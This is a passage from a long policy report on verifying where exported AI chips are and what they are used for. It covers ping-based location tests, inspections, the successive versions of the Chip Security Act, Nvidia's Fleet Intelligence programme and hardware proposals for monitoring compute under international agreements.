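| Machine with a B200 | 169 | 79 | Within 44 km of the claimed site | 11 of 11 |

The nearest measuring point to the B200 got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, so at fibre speed the chip could be at most 79 km away. In the Sofia test the tightest limit was 40 times as large, and the delays couldn't rule out Reykjavik. Accuracy depends heavily on having a measuring point close to the machine.

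The B200 test also shows why the servers' positions matter. One of the 169 devices reported a reply too fast to be physically possible from its registered location. Alpay and Alpay concluded that the registered location was wrong and discarded the reading. They could do this because the other 168 devices agreed, but a sparse network might not have revealed the mistake.

These tests timed replies from the machine's network connection, not signed replies from the chip. To link the chip to those replies, Alpay and Alpay measured tiny differences in how quickly each part of a chip reads memory, which form a kind of fingerprint. Their method distinguished two chips with complete accuracy, but the chips were different models, so the result is weaker evidence that it could distinguish one B200 from thousands of others. They cite earlier research to support that claim. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location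 Verification* (2026) also explores fingerprints, which could provide a second check on a chip's identity if its key leaked.

Neither the H100 demonstration nor these measurements tested the whole system against a determined smuggler. A stronger trial would have thousands of chips in many countries sign their replies while a separate team tried to hide some of the chips.

### Other ways to find a chip

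Satellite positioning can locate a device to within a few metres in the open. But satellite signals often can't get through a data centre's walls, and most AI chips have no receiver. Civilian GPS signals are also easy to fake. IAPS cites researchers who fooled a receiver with equipment costing about $200 and others who steered an $80 million yacht off course. Europe's Galileo satellites offer authenticated signals that are harder to fake, but a data centre would need extra antennas to use them.

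A network address is very easy to check and often indicates the right country, but the owner can route traffic through another country with ordinary commercial software. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) treats network-based evidence as useful alongside other checks but insufficient by itself.

An on-site visit is the most direct way to verify a chip's location, because an inspector can see the building and read the serial numbers. But visits are slow and expensive, and BIS has few inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald report that prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege the defendants set up non-working copies of servers with relabelled serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. To detect non-working copies, an inspector could turn on a sample of the chips and have each one sign a message.

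Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to an American embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. If 10% of a company's chips were in China, 30 random requests would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% were there, it would take about 300 requests to reach 95%. If the 50,000 Megaspeed chips that Nvidia couldn't find at first had gone to China, ten requests would have had about a 99% chance of including at least one.

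Such requests shouldn't disrupt data centres much, because their staff already replace faulty chips. But an owner could put the right label on the wrong chip. Avellar and Grunewald still rate the method as highly effective, while Tavenner (2026) reports in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that CSET's researchers consider mail-in checks not secure enough. If the embassy also checked the returned chip's key, a false label would matter much less.

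American officials hid trackers only in selected AI chip shipments that were already under investigation, according to Reuters' sources in *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*, a report carried by Harapan Daily. The trackers follow chips in transit, when pings don't work, and can help investigators build a criminal case. But a smuggler who finds a tracker can remove it, and investigators have to know which shipments to follow.

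| Method | Cost | Accuracy | Ease of deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | A receiver and antenna at each site or on each chip | About 3 to 100 metres outdoors | Easy with ordinary civilian signals |
| Network address | Very low | Often the right country | Very easy |
| Ping-based verification | Under $1 million for the software, then $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year | About 10 to 1,000 km | Hard if the keys and servers are secure |
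| On-site inspection | High for each visit | Exact for the chips checked that day | Difficult, but possible with fake equipment |
| Shipment tracker | A device and investigators' time for each shipment | Usually precise while it has a signal | Easy once someone finds it |

CSET's researchers judged five categories of methods by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only on-site inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, and pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in all of them.

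The result strongly supports using pings as the routine check, though it depends on the researchers' model of how smugglers behave. Inspectors are still needed because a ping can show that something is wrong at a data centre, but not what. CSET recommends inspections for that purpose. Avellar and Grunewald similarly propose regular pings for most chips and visits when the results look suspicious.

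### What needs new hardware

Recent data-centre chips such as the H100 already have a secret key and can prove their identity to another computer. Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, thinks Nvidia could add location checks through a firmware update without much work. An ordinary processor in the same server would carry the chip's signed messages to and from the internet, and the owner would have to let them through the data centre's security systems.

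Nvidia acknowledged in 2025 that sending limited information about a chip's location was technically feasible. Its monitoring software estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*.

Most of the cost would be for the network of servers. Transformer reports an estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, which gives the $2.5 million to $12.5 million in the table. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), IAPS originally estimated that setting up and running the system for several years would cost under $1 million, but it assumed only several dozen servers. Even $12.5 million would buy only about 370 chips at the price Megaspeed paid.

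Experts disagree more about how long the checks would take to introduce and how secure they would be. Transformer cited an IAPS estimate that Nvidia could introduce them in as little as six months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also rates ping-based tracking as highly feasible but estimates that it would take two to four years. It says the H100 may not be secure enough against owners who reinstall old firmware, and that new chips could be needed. A new chip design typically takes two to three years, so much of the disagreement is about how determined an opponent the system has to withstand.

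New hardware could better protect the key and firmware, or place the chip closer to the processor that carries its messages. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes the software version as possible in the near term and says versions with strong tamper protection still need research. Consumer and workstation cards often lack the identity check found in data-centre chips. A firmware update might not be enough for those cards, and fingerprinting is still at an early stage.

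An update also works only on chips whose owners install it. Buyers of smuggled chips in China have no reason to install it, and Nvidia can't make a disconnected chip download anything. Officials could treat chips that never updated as suspicious if they had records of who bought them, but pings wouldn't locate the un-updated chips already in China.

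## The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own location checks

Software that reports a chip's location helps officials only if the chip's owner has to run it. The Chip Security Act would make location checks, or an approved substitute, a condition of exporting AI chips. Nvidia began imposing its own checks on some customers while Congress was still negotiating the Act.

### Three versions of the text

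Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Senate's *Chip Security Act* on 8 May 2025. The bill would require the Commerce Department to mandate location verification on advanced AI chips before export, and would give it 180 days to do so (Cotton, 2025). Bill Huizenga introduced the House version a week later, and it defines a security mechanism in the same words (Rep. Huizenga's office, *Chip Security Act*, 2025).

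The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. Rehman (2026) quotes and criticises the bill's main passages in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. That June, Huizenga offered a further revision as an amendment to the House defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) repeats much of the committee's wording but gives the Commerce Department more freedom.

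| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic requirement | Location verification | A mechanism that can show whether a chip has gone illegally to a country of concern | The same, as far as Commerce's own recommendations support it |
| Deadline for the basic requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Reports of possible diversion | Required | Required | Commerce may require them |
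| First study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| If Commerce finds stronger mechanisms appropriate | It must require them | It may require them | It may require them |

### Which chips the Act covers

All three versions build on BIS's existing export control lists, which include AI chips above the performance thresholds and the servers that contain them. Cotton's bill made no exception for gaming cards, so it would apparently have covered the RTX 4090. Huizenga's June amendment excludes products not designed or marketed for data centres. Many consumer cards can't prove their identity to another computer, so this exclusion avoids a practical problem.

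The requirement applies when someone exports a chip, sends it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. A server already installed in Malaysia wouldn't be covered until its owner sold it or sent it elsewhere. The June amendment also exempts chips inside the United States, so the requirement wouldn't affect Nvidia's Chinese-owned customers in California unless they shipped their chips abroad.

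### What counts as a security mechanism

Cotton's bill allowed any software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism, provided that it verified location. By July 2025, a draft published by the U.S. House of Representatives listed periodic on-site audits as an example. The June 2026 amendment gives four options:

1. Periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site.
2. Periodic attestations, in which a company certifies that it can account for all its chips.
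3. Ping-based location verification using a trusted server.
4. Any other mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, that Commerce finds can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip to a country of concern.

Commerce chooses among these methods and may vary the requirements by region and company. Only American companies, their subsidiaries and others that Commerce considers reliable can use attestations. An American company must also show that it keeps secure control of the chips until it disposes of them. Microsoft could probably certify the chips in its Malaysian data centre. Commerce would have good reason to demand pings or audits from a new rental company with unclear owners, such as Megaspeed in 2023.

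Commerce could therefore carry out the Act without requiring any pings. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), an appeal from the think tank's advocacy arm on the eve of the committee vote, described the bill as making chipmakers adopt "technical security measures". That accurately described Cotton's version, but the committee's text also let Commerce accept an inspector's visit. The June amendment adds that the Act doesn't direct Commerce to mandate location checks that need physical changes to a chip, so pings would have to work through software or firmware.

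### The duty to report diversion

Cotton's bill would have required a company with an export licence to tell BIS if it obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. A company that did not look for such information would have had little to report.

The committee's text, as Rehman quotes it, reverses the burden by requiring a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone illegally to a country of concern, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. If a crate of chips left for Thailand and none of them ever responded to a ping, the exporter might have had no credible information of diversion to report under the 2025 bill. The committee's text would require a report because the chips had not responded.

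The newer duty is narrower in another respect. If a buyer had moved chips from Singapore to Malaysia without permission, Cotton's bill would have required a report because the chips were no longer where the licence said. Under the 2026 texts, a ping from Malaysia would show that the chips weren't in China, so the exporter would have to report the move only if Commerce had named Malaysia a country of concern.

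Huizenga's June amendment made the reporting duty optional, changing what Commerce's rule "includes" to what it "may include". If Commerce left the duty out, a company could learn that hundreds of chips had stopped responding and not tell BIS until asked. The amendment lets BIS keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, and demand information for that record from anyone involved in designing, selling, guarding or distributing the chips. Cotton's bill let BIS demand such information only from companies with a licence or other export authorisation.

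### The kill-switch clause

Nvidia had more reason to worry about the 2025 bill than the bill's supporters later acknowledged. Cotton's text directed Commerce to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, and to require any additional mechanism it judged appropriate. It had no clause on kill switches, but slowing or disabling a smuggled chip would have counted as modifying its functionality. This version was before Congress when David Reber published Nvidia's attack on kill switches in August 2025.

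The June 2026 amendment drops that phrase and adds the clause that supporters say rules out kill switches and geofencing. It also covers mechanisms that would "meaningfully undermine the cybersecurity" of a chip, which addresses part of Reber's security argument.

The clause provides only that the Act doesn't direct Commerce to require such mechanisms. A future commerce secretary could argue that the Act still permits them, since the department may later require "enhanced" mechanisms to prevent unauthorised use. A court might well reject that argument, because Congress plainly meant to reassure buyers.

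### How the committee voted

Reports of the March vote differ. Bloomberg Law reported that afternoon that the committee had approved the bill by voice vote. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* gives a count of 42–0. The committee's press release doesn't give a tally.

The 42–0 count is probably the formal result, because a voice vote produces no numbers. Both accounts can also be right, since committees often approve a bill by voice and take a recorded vote later in the same session. Either way, no member is on record as opposing the bill.

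Supporters presented the bill as a way to make exports safer. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes Chairman Brian Mast as saying that a country exporting advanced chips needs confidence that they won't reach the Chinese military. Huizenga said the bill had benefited from the administration's technical help and industry feedback, and John Moolenaar said it would put the White House's AI Action Plan into effect.

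Recent prosecutions helped the bill's supporters. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes an alleged scheme in which smugglers used hair dryers to move labels between servers. It also describes a case, announced the day before the vote, that involved 600 Nvidia chips worth $170 million. That is more than $280,000 each, so the 600 items were probably servers with eight chips apiece, or nearly 5,000 chips in total.

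### The Semiconductor Industry Association's objections

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America.

A worldwide system for checking exported chips would be new. The association is also right that nobody has tested one at full scale, so it isn't clear how often one would raise false alarms.

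The objection that location checks are infeasible is harder to defend. The 2025 and 2026 texts allow only techniques that are feasible on the day the Act becomes law, so Commerce couldn't lawfully require pings if they didn't work. The committee's text also let Commerce choose audits and attestations, which companies have used for decades. When Foster and Huizenga introduced the House bill, Foster said "we have the technical tools", Reuters reported.

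Cost is another possible objection. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. It puts the private cost below $214 million a year, but that figure covers only companies that must answer information requests without needing a licence. The office doesn't count new licence conditions as a mandate, so its estimate leaves out what Nvidia and its licensed customers would spend on the checks.

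The June amendment further protects the industry by letting Commerce waive the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and if its other powers can't deal with large volumes of untracked foreign chips. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. A waiver would be hard to justify while Huawei can't meet demand even in China. But if Huawei began exporting in volume, Nvidia could use the clause to revive its argument that American rules drive buyers to Chinese chips.

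Supporters offer the industry the prospect of easier exports in return. Cotton's bill expressed the hope that secure chips would allow larger and faster shipments to partner countries. The June amendment asks Commerce for any recommendations to loosen export rules for chips with security mechanisms, but doesn't require it to loosen them.

### Periodic inspections and long deadlines

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, argues that the committee's version is too weak, partly because it uses the word "periodic". A company that knows when auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment off the site or borrow chips to fill the gaps. Nuclear inspectors make surprise visits for this reason.

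The criticism is sound, but Commerce could fix the problem without Congress by writing a rule that requires periodic audits to come at short notice. Staffing may be harder to fix. The budget office expects the ten extra employees to write regulations, process licences, find unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. If Commerce relied on frequent audits, it would probably need exporters or outside auditors to do most of them, and an auditor paid by the exporter has less reason to be suspicious.

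Rehman also objects to the deadlines. If the Act became law at the end of December 2026, Commerce would have until December 2027 to require basic mechanisms. Cotton's 180-day deadline would have fallen in June 2027. Commerce would have until December 2028 to study stronger mechanisms and until December 2030 to require them. Nvidia sells roughly six million chips a year at its late 2026 pace, and those it exports before the rule takes effect would be exempt until someone moved or resold them.

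Part of the extra time in the June amendment is for public consultation and a report to Congress. Commerce would have to report within 210 days, propose a rule within 270 and finish it within a year. If Commerce took the full 270 days, it would have about three months to finalize the rule, which is short for one that has to work in many countries, including some that restrict sending data abroad. Commerce could also move faster than these deadlines require.

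Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, lengthened the deadlines. That is plausible, but *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025), an August 2025 draft, had already moved the first deadline to one year. The association's statement came seven months later, in March. The association may have lobbied privately before the draft, but Huizenga could also have concluded that six months was too short.

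### The Act in the 2027 defence bill

*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Sen. Banks's office, reports that the industry's lobbying differed from bill to bill when senators added the Act and two other chip bills to their version of the 2027 NDAA in July 2026. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

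Support for the chip measures grew after Huang's resignation. On 30 November Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said the defence bill should keep advanced American technology from China. Tim Scott endorsed the measures on 3 December. The next day Faisal wrote, citing Bloomberg, that leaders might release the text within the week.

The Act had not become law by 4 December, and the negotiators could still keep the committee's compulsory reports, adopt Huizenga's optional ones or write something else.

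### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced its own monitoring software, later called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Customers install a small program on their servers, and the program sends data to an online dashboard that Nvidia hosts. Nvidia presented the software mainly as a maintenance tool. Operators can see how hard their chips are working, how much power they use, whether they are overheating and where errors occur, and can group the chips by data centre.

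The same data can indicate which country a chip is in. Newsroom America writes that Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but wouldn't say whether the software could prevent smuggling. Nvidia said the program could read a chip's condition but not change its settings, which distinguishes it from a kill switch.

At first, customers decided whether to install the program, and the results were mainly for them. But Nvidia hosts the dashboard, so it can see the data too.

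### Foster's account of what Nvidia said privately

Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that in private talks Nvidia's representatives had said "of course we can do this" about tracking chips. Nvidia didn't comment.

Foster co-sponsored the Act, so he has an interest in showing that it is practical, and nobody else has confirmed the conversation. His account is still credible, because Nvidia had already built software that could report a chip's location. But the remark that Nvidia "can do this" could have meant only that its engineers could write the software, not that the software would work against a government determined to fake a chip's location.

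If Foster is right, the association told the public that tracking might be impossible while its most important member told a lawmaker that it was possible. A trade group can disagree with one of its members in good faith, since a smaller chipmaker may lack Nvidia's software and engineers. But Nvidia could have corrected the claim as it applied to its own chips, and according to the magazine, it had never said publicly that tracking was possible.

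Foster said he hadn't asked why Nvidia didn't adopt such tools voluntarily. He also plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require an advanced chip to have a valid licence before it could connect, an idea he first raised in May 2025.

### The programme of 30 November 2026

Nvidia made its software compulsory for some customers less than three weeks after Foster's interview and a day before Huang was questioned in the House. Dille's *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (2026) dates the announcement to 30 November. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), the requirement covers "neoclouds" based outside the United States. Neoclouds mainly rent out AI chips, unlike general cloud providers such as Amazon or Microsoft.

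These companies will have to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their Nvidia products, so that BIS can audit them. The software estimates location from message delays, much as ping-based verification does, but Nvidia hasn't published error rates. IANS doesn't mention a schedule for the checks or a penalty for failing one.

Nvidia can penalize a customer by refusing to sell to it. It did so with Megaspeed, but Teter testified that Nvidia hadn't told the government about the block. If Nvidia handled a failed location check the same way, BIS might not learn of it until the next audit, which would give the customer time to move the chips or invent an explanation.

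As part of the programme, Nvidia is also looking for an outside candidate to become chief compliance officer. The officer would report to Huang, but would also report directly to the board, which could help them refuse a sale that Huang wanted. A new vice president will oversee intelligence and national security work.

### How the programme compares with the Act

| | Chip Security Act | Nvidia's programme |
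|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | All makers of covered chips, including AMD | Nvidia |
| Customers | Any foreign buyer of covered data-centre chips | Non-American neoclouds |
| Method | Commerce chooses among audits, attestations, pings and others | Fleet Intelligence |
| Access to results | BIS may demand data and keep a central record | The customer and Nvidia, with BIS audits |
| Failure to confirm a location | A required report in the March text, an optional one in June's | No announced duty to report |
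| Penalty | The penalties of export control law | No announced penalty, though Nvidia could stop sales |
| Start | Within a year of enactment | Announced in November 2026 |
| Power to end it | Congress, or Commerce through a limited waiver | Nvidia |

The most important difference is who must comply. Both systems would have covered Megaspeed. The Act would have covered the Bangkok company in the Super Micro case, because someone exported servers to it, but Nvidia's programme would have done so only if Nvidia knew about the company and classed it as a neocloud. A smuggler could avoid that classification by claiming to want the servers for its own research. Nvidia's programme would not have covered Hao Global, the Texas company that admitted smuggling. The June amendment wouldn't have covered Hao Global's chips either while they were in the United States, and a smuggler who exports without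 a licence is unlikely to install a location check first.

Nvidia's approach has advantages. It could start immediately and, because it relies on software, could include chips that neoclouds installed years ago, while Commerce would need a year to write a rule that mostly applies to future shipments. Nvidia also knows which customers depend on its next deliveries, and a growing rental company may worry more about losing those deliveries than about a distant legal case.

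But Nvidia earns money from the companies it would be checking. A failed check could lose it a customer worth billions of dollars, so it has a motive to accept a weak explanation. A duty to report failed checks to BIS would remove some of that discretion. Commerce might still accept Fleet Intelligence as a mechanism under the Act if it trusted Nvidia's servers. Nvidia would then keep its system but could no longer choose whom to check or what to report.

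Neither system shows who is renting a chip. Commerce announced a separate rule on remote access on 16 November to deal with that gap.

### Whether Nvidia's position has changed

Nvidia now requires some customers to run software that was optional a year earlier, so it can no longer argue convincingly that foreign buyers would reject any location check.

Nvidia's position on legislation has changed less. Mills reported that as late as September 2026, Nvidia and AMD were pressing the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions in the defence bill. In its November statement, Nvidia said it had confidence in Congress, working with the administration, to decide which chips countries of concern may buy and how many. This is a notable concession from a company that had spent the previous year fighting such limits, but it concerns sales and doesn't endorse compulsory tracking.

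Nvidia also said it had "always supported" giving American and allied customers first access to its best chips. But it had opposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over China by law. These positions are compatible only if Nvidia favours that priority but objects to being legally required to provide it, and it has treated location checks the same way.

Nvidia hasn't changed its view of kill switches, and Fleet Intelligence is consistent with that view because it doesn't disable anything. If the Act passes, Commerce will have to ask chipmakers which mechanisms they consider workable. Nvidia could then support location pings for every foreign buyer, with failures reported to BIS, or argue for attestations and occasional audits, which would leave most of its customers untracked.

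## What Nvidia's stance means for governing AI through hardware

The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own programme deal mainly with where chips are. Compute governance researchers also want to know what chips are doing, so that a government could check how companies, or other governments, develop AI. Chipmakers would have to build some of the functions this requires into their chips, and Nvidia makes most AI chips.

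### Why researchers focus on chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the full argument that chips are easier to govern than software or data. Chips are physical products from very few companies, so it is possible to exclude buyers. Nvidia designed over 90% of the graphics processors in data centres. Chips are also detectable, because large training runs need thousands of them and a lot of electricity, and quantifiable, because people can count chips and operations.

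Regulators therefore have to deal with only a few companies, but each can do a lot to help or obstruct them. Sastry and colleagues thought governments could use computing power to see who is developing AI, influence who gets to develop it, and enforce rules. They were most cautious about enforcing rules through the chips themselves, which they called "highly speculative".

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* later rated 20 mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most are among the least developed. These include tamper-resistant counting of a chip's operations, proof of how a developer trained a model, and off-switches.

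Other findings weaken the claim that large training runs are easy to detect. The same paper reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether models trained this way can keep up with the best ones. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) describes how the cost of reproducing a capability tends to fall once one developer has demonstrated it, which gives more people reason to acquire it. Controls on large clusters are therefore better suited to the newest models than to capabilities that have become cheap.

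### Records of large training runs

A government can learn about many large training runs without adding any new function to the chips. Most AI developers rent their chips, and cloud companies already record how many each customer uses and for how long. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations and computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, about the capacity of 100,000 H100s. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union still places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but it relies on figures from the companies.

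A chip could help check those figures by counting its own operations. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, not for resisting tampering by the chip's owner. Nvidia would have to protect the counters and have each chip sign its total.

Someone would also have to add up the computation used across separate runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives the example of BLOOM, a language model whose training took 5.8 × 10^23 operations. A developer could in theory have presented that work as 58 separate runs of 10^22 operations, each small enough to escape a reporting rule.

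### Proof of what a chip was used for

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes how a chip could help prove what it had done. Secure boot makes the chip run only approved firmware, so its owner can't replace the reporting software. The chip then signs a record of the code and data that produced a model.

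A related function, confidential computing, lets an inspector run an agreed test on a secret model and see only whether it passed. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted versions of this technology with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software.

Nvidia's H100 has both functions, though its confidential computing is better suited to checking one chip than to checking a training run that uses thousands. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) found that AMD, Intel and Apple also sell chips with many of the necessary features. But it warned that engineers hadn't designed the commercial versions to withstand a well-funded attacker who has physical access to the chip.

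Inspectors could instead repeat part of a training run. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals and records which data it used between them. Inspectors choose some intervals at random, rerun them on computers they trust and compare the results. This needs no special function in the developer's chips. However, a developer might forge records that pass this check, so inspectors would need further tests.

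### Licences and off-switches

CNAS also proposed operating licences, which would let a regulator control a chip as well as get information about it. The chip would regularly need a new digital licence and would stop working without one. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) estimated that some existing chips could support this within a year through a firmware update. In a RAND design, a chip with an expired licence would run at 1% of its normal performance.

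A follow-up paper, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), proposed putting thousands of small security blocks into future chips, each checking separately for permission, so that an attacker could not unlock the chip by defeating a single part. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up at most 0.5% of a chip with 80 billion transistors, like the H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* questions whether blocks that small could include enough protection against physical attacks.

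CNAS says these licences don't require secret monitoring or insecure back doors, but whoever can withhold one still has a kill switch.

### Checking an international agreement

If the United States and China agreed not to release very powerful models until they had tested them for certain dangers, the agreement would restrain both countries, whereas Amodei wants an American lead to allow time for safety work. Each country would have to check that the other was using its known data centres only as declared and had no large hidden ones.

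Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to do this:

1. Security functions in the chips.
2. Devices that record data passing between chips.
3. Sensors that measure physical signals such as power use.
4. Programmes for whistleblowers.
5. Interviews with staff.
6. Ordinary intelligence work.

The security functions need the chipmaker's cooperation. The most thorough recording devices also need it, because engineers would have to redesign proprietary hardware next to the chips. Inspectors could use the other methods without the chipmaker's help.

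Hidden data centres are a harder problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight treaty proposals and concluded that detecting these sites would be the first part of enforcement to fail as dangerous AI came to need less computing power. Satellites can reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners, but matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. It looked only for large sites, so a government could probably find more.

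*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that a country could do forbidden research in a small secret data centre and then use the results in a large declared one. Better monitoring of the declared chips wouldn't reveal where the research was done.

### How much Nvidia can block

Nvidia objects to kill switches, backdoors and compulsory tracking, but it already sells secure boot and confidential computing to customers who want to protect their data. The table shows what each use would still require from Nvidia.

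| Use | What the chip must do | Chipmaker's role | Effect if Nvidia won't help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of large training runs | Nothing if cloud companies report; otherwise count operations and sign the total | Protect the counters | Small for rented chips, larger for chips that developers own |
| Proof of what a chip was used for | Sign a record of the code and data | Write or approve the firmware | Blocks the most precise method, but inspectors can still rerun the work |
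| Verification of an agreement | Nothing if inspectors use outside equipment | Needed for checks inside the chip and the most thorough network devices | Makes checks less precise |
| Licences and off-switches | Slow down or stop without permission | Design the function and approve the firmware | Blocks the use unless a law compels Nvidia |

Nvidia can also block these ideas without lobbying, by not working on them. Under secure boot, the chip's manufacturer normally approves firmware, so outsiders can't add a protected reporting function to Nvidia's existing chips without Nvidia's approval. Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to transfer that authority to an inspector, but Nvidia would presumably have to cooperate or face a legal order.

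### Monitoring from outside the chip

Recent experiments make outside equipment look more promising. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a current sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200. He trained the monitoring software only on recordings of the chip running a finished model or sitting idle, the two permitted activities. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods in which the chip was training a model, even when he disguised the training.

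In a test, continuous monitoring detected all 188 hidden training sessions, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

Kimpson used one chip and a model of only 168 million parameters, and didn't test the method against an operator who kept adapting to the detector. The method also depends on an uncorrupted recording of permitted work. If the operator corrupts that recording, the monitor can later miss training without giving any warning.

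*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device for every link between a data centre and the outside world. The device would compute hashes of the data passing through, which are short codes that change if the data changes. Inspectors would keep the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. Inspectors could later demand some of the data, have a secure facility check it against the hashes, and test whether the declared work could have produced it.

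They wouldn't have to check everything. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks will find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

With 3,200 checks, inspectors would have a 96% chance of catching an operator who had falsified 0.1% of its records, however many records there were. Optical splitters would let the operator see everything the device sent to the inspectors, so the two sides wouldn't need a processor that both trusted. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

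The device makes it hard to send out the results of secret work but doesn't directly prevent the work. Inspectors would also have to make sure the building had no other connection.

Neither system requires Nvidia to change its chips, but installing the equipment everywhere would be a large job. Baker and colleagues say precise monitoring might need a device for every chip, and Nvidia sells roughly six million chips a year. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but would make undeclared work harder to detect. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes combining specialised hardware in data centres with a separate, jointly verified data centre for confidential checks.

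### Law, customers and other suppliers

Congress can require hardware safeguards that Nvidia won't offer voluntarily, but it can't easily make them secure, because a reluctant company could meet a legal deadline with a weak design. CNAS expects chip companies to do most of the development themselves and estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to build adequate protection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it.

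CNAS suggested giving chipmakers access to export markets in return for installing specified security features. CNAS (2024) later proposed exempting hardware with such features from new restrictions. Nvidia has less reason to want this bargain now that it forecasts rapid growth without data-centre sales to China, though it could still value secure access to the Gulf and Southeast Asia. The BIS rule on the H200 could have tried the idea, but its published conditions focused on buyers, quantities and laboratory tests.

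Large customers can also influence chip design. At a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Enabling a Resilient U.S. Microelectronics Ecosystem* (2024), Chris Irvine of the chipmaker Qualcomm described security work driven largely by the demands of major customers such as cloud providers. But those customers want to protect their own data, and have less reason to pay for functions that report on them to a government. Cloud providers are more useful as record-keepers, since they can report large rentals of computing power without waiting for Nvidia to act.

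Rival chipmakers are only a partial alternative. Google and Huawei have built or announced forms of confidential computing, and a government could favour a company that added stronger checks. But AMD joined Nvidia in lobbying against the 2026 chip measures, and a treaty would have to cover every major manufacturer's chips.

Governments may make more progress with Nvidia's suppliers than with Nvidia. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that AI chips need and that only three companies make high-bandwidth memory. Officials could count new chips at the factories and follow them to declared data centres without any change to Nvidia's designs, but the count would miss chips sold before it began.

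### Objections that don't depend on Nvidia

Remote control over AI chips could give a few governments power over much of the world economy. Sastry and colleagues warn that officials might use it to suppress opponents, or that large companies might use the rules to keep out competitors. Countries could require several governments to approve a shutdown or a large training run, just as using some nuclear weapons requires authorisation from more than one person. But if every government had to approve a training run, any one of them could block another country's legitimate work.

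Baker and colleagues suggest a design in which the country under inspection issues its own licences while inspectors watch the requests. The inspectors would learn which chips were in use but couldn't turn them off.

Surveillance is a danger even if nobody can disable a chip, because detailed records of computing could expose trade secrets or private activity. Sastry and colleagues would limit governance to industrial-scale computing. They estimate that data-centre AI chips were fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips made in 2022. This limit would protect ordinary users for now, but if people learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, governments will have a reason to monitor smaller systems.

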